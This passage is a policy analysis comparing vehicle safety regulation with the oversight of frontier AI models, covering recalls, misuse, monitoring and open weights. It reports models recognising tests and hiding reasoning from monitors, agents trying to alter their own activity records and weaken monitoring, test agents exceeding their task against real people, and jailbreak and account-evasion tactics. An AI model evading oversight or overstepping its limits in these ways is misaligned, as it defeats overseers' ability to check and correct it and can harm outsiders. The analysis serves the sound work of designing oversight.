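| California under SB 53, models | None; the state can only seek fines | Not applicable | In force |

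In the EU, the Commission could order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. No US federal agency has a comparable power designed for frontier models, so the government would probably need a court order under a general law, such as a consumer protection statute.

The British single-infraction test for vehicles would not work for a chatbot. A popular chatbot may break its developer's rules tens of thousands of times a day, so the authority could suspend it whenever it liked. A threshold agreed in advance, like that of a safety performance indicator, would be fairer for common failures. Waiting for a failure rate would be reckless for help with weapons, so the trigger there could be a test showing that the safeguards no longer work.

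The slow regulatory process is also a problem. OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o within four days of releasing the sycophantic update, sooner than the ten working days normally allowed for a reply. An authority's power matters mainly when the developer disagrees that there is a problem. In such cases, the British provision for temporary suspension during an investigation would be useful, but the AI Act has no explicit equivalent for general-purpose models.

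Suddenly withdrawing a model can itself do harm. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries around the time of Italy's ChatGPT ban. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the block increased. People and businesses rely on these models far more now. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had become attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

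An invented example shows how an authority might weigh these harms. Suppose a fault in a model harms 25 people a day and will take 30 days to repair. Leaving the model in service would harm 750 people. Immediate withdrawal would harm 200 people at once, because hospitals and other services would be unprepared. It would then harm five more a day, or 350 in total. With three days' notice, the fault would harm 75 people before withdrawal, but preparation might cut the initial harm from 200 to 20. With five more harmed on each of the remaining 27 days, the total would be 230. If the repair took only five days, immediate withdrawal would harm more people (225) than leaving the model in service (125).

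An authority would rarely know these numbers, but it could reduce the harm of withdrawal in advance by requiring critical services to keep a tested alternative. It could also order something narrower than withdrawal, as the British minister can by changing a vehicle's conditions. It could, for example, have the developer switch off one tool or return users to an earlier model, provided the earlier model does not have the same fault. Giving notice would be a mistake if the model could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, because the attacker could use the model during the notice period.

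## Assumptions about vehicles that frontier models do not meet

Most hazards in the vehicle standards are conditions like fog, which can't plan around a notice period the way an attacker can. The vehicle mechanisms largely rest on four assumptions: users don't intend harm, a system behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, the manufacturer can reach every unit, and harm happens near the product, where somebody notices it. Frontier models violate all four, some more completely than others.

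### Users who intend harm

ISO 21448 counts a driver's overconfidence as misuse, but its definition of misuse excludes deliberately altering the system or using it to cause harm. ISO refers manufacturers to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, for attacks on a vehicle's security weaknesses. That standard covers cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from concept to decommissioning (ISO/SAE, 2021).

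Neither standard covers the deliberate misuse of a sound car. If someone steers one into a crowd, nobody has attacked its software and it has no functional insufficiency. Vehicle engineers can mostly leave that driver to the police, who have a number plate and usually a suspect at the scene. Such cases are central for AI developers, since much of the deliberate misuse they report involves a customer asking a working model for help in harming somebody else.

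Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from romance scams to weapons development. Some of the groups adapted when Anthropic blocked them. Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning for training their own models. When it banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another set. Staff at another Chinese developer, Zhipu, stopped using Anthropic's best-protected public model and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's product, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker.

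*Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes a similar move in biology. When Claude refused the most sensitive requests in a project to alter a virus, the platform the researchers were using sent those requests to a rival model.

Attackers will look for the least protected model that can do the job, which may be an older one that the same developer still sells. A better filter on one model may therefore only move the harm to another. An earlier version may have weaker safeguards against misuse, which also complicates restoring it as a fallback.

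Persistence matters as much as choice of model. Suppose a filter misses 2% of harmful requests, the limit used in the draft indicator for weapons. If each attempt is independent, an attacker's chance of getting through at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − 0.98ᵏ

If a safeguard misses 2% of attempts, an attacker's chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 35th attempt. Banning an account after three attempts cuts the chance per account to about 6%, but an attacker with twelve accounts still has about a 50% chance overall. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so their later attempts are probably better than their first. A low miss rate therefore protects people only if the developer can recognise an attacker who returns.

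Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, work out who is behind it, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they learned. Engineers who investigate false braking do much of the same work, but they have no culprit to identify and no reason to expect anyone to alter the road sign that triggered the braking to get around their fix.

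Reviewing a user's activity as a whole can reveal harm that a filter on single conversations would miss. In one of Anthropic's cases, a buyer in Russia used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. The requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches each looked ordinary, and the purpose became clear only from the account as a whole. In another case, weapons developers split their work across sessions so that no single session revealed the full aim.

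*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The user's technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score. Anthropic used the findings to extend its classifiers. It now blocks some prohibited requests in real time on its most capable models, while letting verified security professionals continue related work.

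These figures can't serve as safety performance indicators. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts Anthropic missed.

Investigators can also misjudge users' intentions. Anthropic says the users in its biology cases were working scientists, and it does not assert that they intended harm. The same experiment may contribute to a vaccine or a weapon, and a developer often can't tell which from the text.

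The effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards is a more useful measure against attackers. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) search for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, although they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. A developer could set a threshold for this time, such as at least 100 hours for skilled testers. It would have to repeat the test regularly, because others can copy a jailbreak in minutes once someone publishes it.

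### Systems that respond to being watched

The tests in the vehicle standards depend on an unstated assumption that a system behaves the same when nobody is watching. ISO's example of a validation target is a set number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. Those hours are evidence about later driving only if the car would have driven the same way without engineers observing it.

Developers can no longer assume that a frontier model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested or monitored. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

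For a while, this written reasoning seemed to solve the problem, because a monitor could read what a model was planning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), written by researchers from several organisations, called reading it a promising but imperfect way to detect an intention to misbehave, and warned that it might be fragile. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) was more reassuring, finding that frontier models had little control over the content of their reasoning, which would make it hard for them to hide a plan.

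The later results are worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Better pretraining and some design changes improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning could increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. It also describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, so a decline in monitorability affects an argument it already relies on.

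AISI had warned of this in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how audits, monitoring and incident investigations might change. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

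GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out its reasoning. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will therefore have less to read, even if the model is not concealing anything. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both reported that their newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones.

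AISI measured how well models control their reasoning when a tester explicitly tells them to, but has no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use. Even the recent models had trouble sustaining this control over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning.

These findings weaken the inference from clean tests. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do in use. Then *n* clean tests count as only (1 − *r*)*n*, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of

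3 / [(1 − *r*)*n*]

For 10,000 clean tests and *r* = 0.96, the bound is 0.75% instead of 0.03%. The real adjustment is probably smaller, because considering whether a situation is a test falls well short of recognising one, and a model may behave well for reasons other than being tested. But more tests of the same kind would not resolve this. What ISO calls the triggering condition could be the model's belief that nobody is watching, which is absent from any test the model recognises.

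Quiet logs are weaker evidence too. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent attempts a forbidden action once in 1,000 tasks, and a 90% chance that it never does. After 5,000 tasks, a bad agent would have made about five attempts. If the monitor catches a share *s* of them, the chance of seeing no alarm from a bad agent is about e⁻⁵ˢ, and Bayes' theorem gives

odds that the agent is bad = (0.1 / 0.9) × e⁻⁵ˢ

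A run of 5,000 tasks without an alarm reduces the probability from 10% to about 0.1% if the monitor catches 90% of attempts, but only to about 6% if it catches 10%. The log is empty in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from *s*, the share of attempts the monitor catches. Developers estimate *s* with staged attempts, and the estimate will be too high if a model conceals real attempts better than staged ones.

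Training may repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. The reward does not come from a monitor, which avoids training the model to produce reasoning that satisfies one. The extra stage improved monitoring of all three models tested whose reasoning had become less informative, one of them through training against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. This is the most promising repair so far, but the evidence comes from test models, and reasoning that is informative on average does not guarantee that a model will reveal a plan it has reason to hide.

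Until there is better evidence, developers should rely on controls that work whether or not the model cooperates. For example, ordinary software can block an agent's access to a database regardless of whether the agent believes it is being observed. Developers can also build tests from real conversations, as OpenAI did in its forecasting study, because these are harder for a model to distinguish from real use. They can also put less weight on the model's reasoning in their safety cases, so that those cases still hold when the reasoning becomes uninformative.

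### Models that nobody can recall

Field monitoring, software updates and recalls all require the manufacturer to be able to reach the vehicles it has sold. A company that hosts its own model meets this condition better than a carmaker does, because it can change the model for every user within hours. A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer change the copies other people run or collect data on how they are used.

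Open-weight models are now close behind closed ones. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

This short gap limits what a recall of a closed model can achieve. If an authority withdrew a new hosted model in January because of a dangerous ability, an open model with a similar ability might become available between May and August. The withdrawal would only delay the danger, whereas a recall of defective brakes can remove the hazard permanently. The delay could still be worthwhile, since defenders could use those months to repair vulnerable software.

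A developer can try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model before it publishes the weights, for example by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. But someone with the weights and suitable data could train the missing knowledge back in.

A developer could also host a model first and publish the weights only after a period of monitored use. A few weeks would be enough to find common failures, but not rare ones or attacks that take months to develop. Instead of fixing the length of this period, the developer could set safety performance indicators in advance that the hosted model must satisfy before release. The evidence would cover only the original model, and people will alter their copies, but the developer would have it before publishing the weights, which cannot be undone.

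After an open model is published, the companies that run it for customers are in the best position to monitor its use. They can keep logs, apply filters and withdraw a version, much as a developer does with a closed model. These measures cover customers who choose convenience over secrecy, but not people who run a copy on their own machines. One group in Anthropic's report was already using a model on the group's internal network alongside Claude, and Anthropic could ban only the Claude accounts.

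Even a hosted service may not be running the model its customers think they are using. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period and presented the answers as Kimi's. If so, any failure data from those requests was about Claude, and Anthropic held the conversations of people who did not know they were using its product. An authority that collected incident reports from hosting companies would need to check which model produced each answer.

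### Harm that the developer does not see

ISO's chain from trigger to harm and the reporting rules both assume that people get hurt near the vehicle. Collisions, airbag deployments and injuries usually leave a damaged car, a witness or a hospital record.

A language model's output can cause harm through several other people and products. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described how Russian operatives used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre aimed at Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published work seems to have been genuine research by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. ChatGPT's logs contained records of only part of the operation, and probably lacked the work that made the centre look credible.

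OpenAI found another Russian campaign by looking for evidence outside its own product. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-written social media posts led to a website of copied academic work and an index that presented Russia favourably. OpenAI thinks the campaign reached relatively few people, which it could judge only by looking at the audience as well as the text.

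Whether a harmful project succeeds can also affect what a developer learns about it. Anthropic's report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for weapons. Anthropic learned of an apparently failed test of a guided rocket because the group returned within hours to ask Claude why it had failed. If the test had worked, the group might have had nothing to ask, and Anthropic might never have heard about the test.

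Other people are often better placed to notice.

| Where harm appears | Who may notice first | What the developer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts on a social network | The network or outside researchers | The text it generated, but not who believed it |
| An app that defrauds its users | An app store, a bank or a victim | The conversations behind the app |
| A company that hackers break into | The company's security staff | The hackers' requests, if they used a hosted model |
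| A patient who follows bad advice | A doctor or relative | Nothing after the answer, unless the patient returns |
| An outside website that a test agent misuses | The website's owner | A full record, if anyone reviews it |

Businesses that deploy a model can supply some of the missing information. A clinic that uses a model to sort patients' messages can compare the model's decisions with what happened to the patients. The clinic would then have to report errors to the developer. A contract could require these reports and, in return, require the developer to warn the clinic about failures at other clinics.

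Platforms can connect cases that no AI developer would recognise as related. Anthropic sent Apple and Google details of a network of fraudulent dating apps, and alerted other AI companies whose models the operators had also used. An app store that removed an app for fraud could, in turn, tell the AI developer which accounts had supplied the app's conversations.

Public bodies would be most useful for recording harms to people who never used the model. Police crash forms have a space for each vehicle involved, and coroners, hospitals and fraud investigators could record whether a chatbot or agent seems to have played a part. Their records would be incomplete, since scam victims may not know that a machine wrote the messages, and a mention of a chatbot in a medical record doesn't show that it caused the harm. But the records would not depend on the developer's classifiers, and investigators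 could compare them with the developer's counts.

### Harm before release

Vehicle approval mainly concerns products that customers can buy, but a frontier model can do damage while its developer or an evaluator is still testing it, as Anthropic's false police tip showed.

Government testers have had the same problem. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in a cyber evaluation went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given them internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added monitoring during the runs and reconsidered the test design. It was able to resume most of its work by 1 October. According to AISI, this was one of several such incidents across the sector.

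Developers also use unreleased models for their own work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions that people already use AI systems to speed up AI research. Unlike a prototype car, which cannot change the design of next year's car, an agent that writes training code could introduce a flaw into every later model.

A frontier model could also interfere with the people monitoring it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their written reasoning remained clear in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had managed to tamper with it. That is partly reassuring, but developers should still store logs where their agents cannot change them.

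In some ways, internal use is easier to monitor than public use. The developer owns the computers, can record every action and doesn't have to protect customers' privacy. The difficulty is getting someone outside the company to read the results. California requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the developer writes them. An authority could ask for a sample of the logs, or have an outside evaluator rerun the monitor on them. A developer could also apply the same release conditions to internal use as to public use, and give a new model access to sensitive systems only after it meets them.

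### How different vehicles really are

Vehicles break these assumptions too. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance* cites 610 automotive security incidents from the company's 2026 report, which shows that carmakers have adversaries. However, VicOne sells vehicle security products, and the count covers the industry broadly, not just attacks on moving cars.

UN Regulation No. 155 concerns a manufacturer's cyber security management system, which the text on EUR-Lex defines as a risk-based approach to protecting vehicles from cyberattacks. The Art of Service's summary of the regulation, *UNECE WP.29 R155 R155-CSMS-INCIDENT*, says that manufacturers must report the results of their monitoring, including new attacks, at least once a year. None of the AI reporting laws requires regular reports of attacks, so AI developers could also borrow this practice from the automotive industry. VicOne cautions that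 a certificate shows only that the processes existed at the time of the audit, not that a vehicle can withstand an attack discovered later.

The scope of ISO 21448 extends beyond the vehicle to remote operators and communication with a back office when these can affect the vehicle's decisions, so it covers a remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus. Owners can alter their cars' software, but the standard does not cover this. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and emitted more outside them, which harmed people who were nowhere near the cars and could not have traced their illness to the pollution.

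A manufacturer's control over its vehicles is also limited. A document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs contains a question for UN regulators about their legal basis for duties that continue after a vehicle's production ends. Under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, manufacturers report on their systems each year only until they stop producing them, although people may drive the cars for many years afterwards.

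Frontier models, then, differ from cars mostly in degree when it comes to attacks and distant harm. Attackers can reach a chatbot more easily than they can reach a car's software, and a model's output can travel further than a car, but carmakers and their regulators have dealt with versions of both problems.

The comparison with vehicles is weaker for models that behave differently when observed. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected emissions tests, so investigators could find it and courts could punish the people responsible. A model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it, and no line of code contains that behavior.

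Models with downloadable weights differ most from vehicles. If an owner disables a safety feature, only that one car becomes unsafe, and police can stop it and an inspector can examine it. Someone who removes a model's safeguards, however, can post the altered copy online, and thousands of people can be running it the next day.
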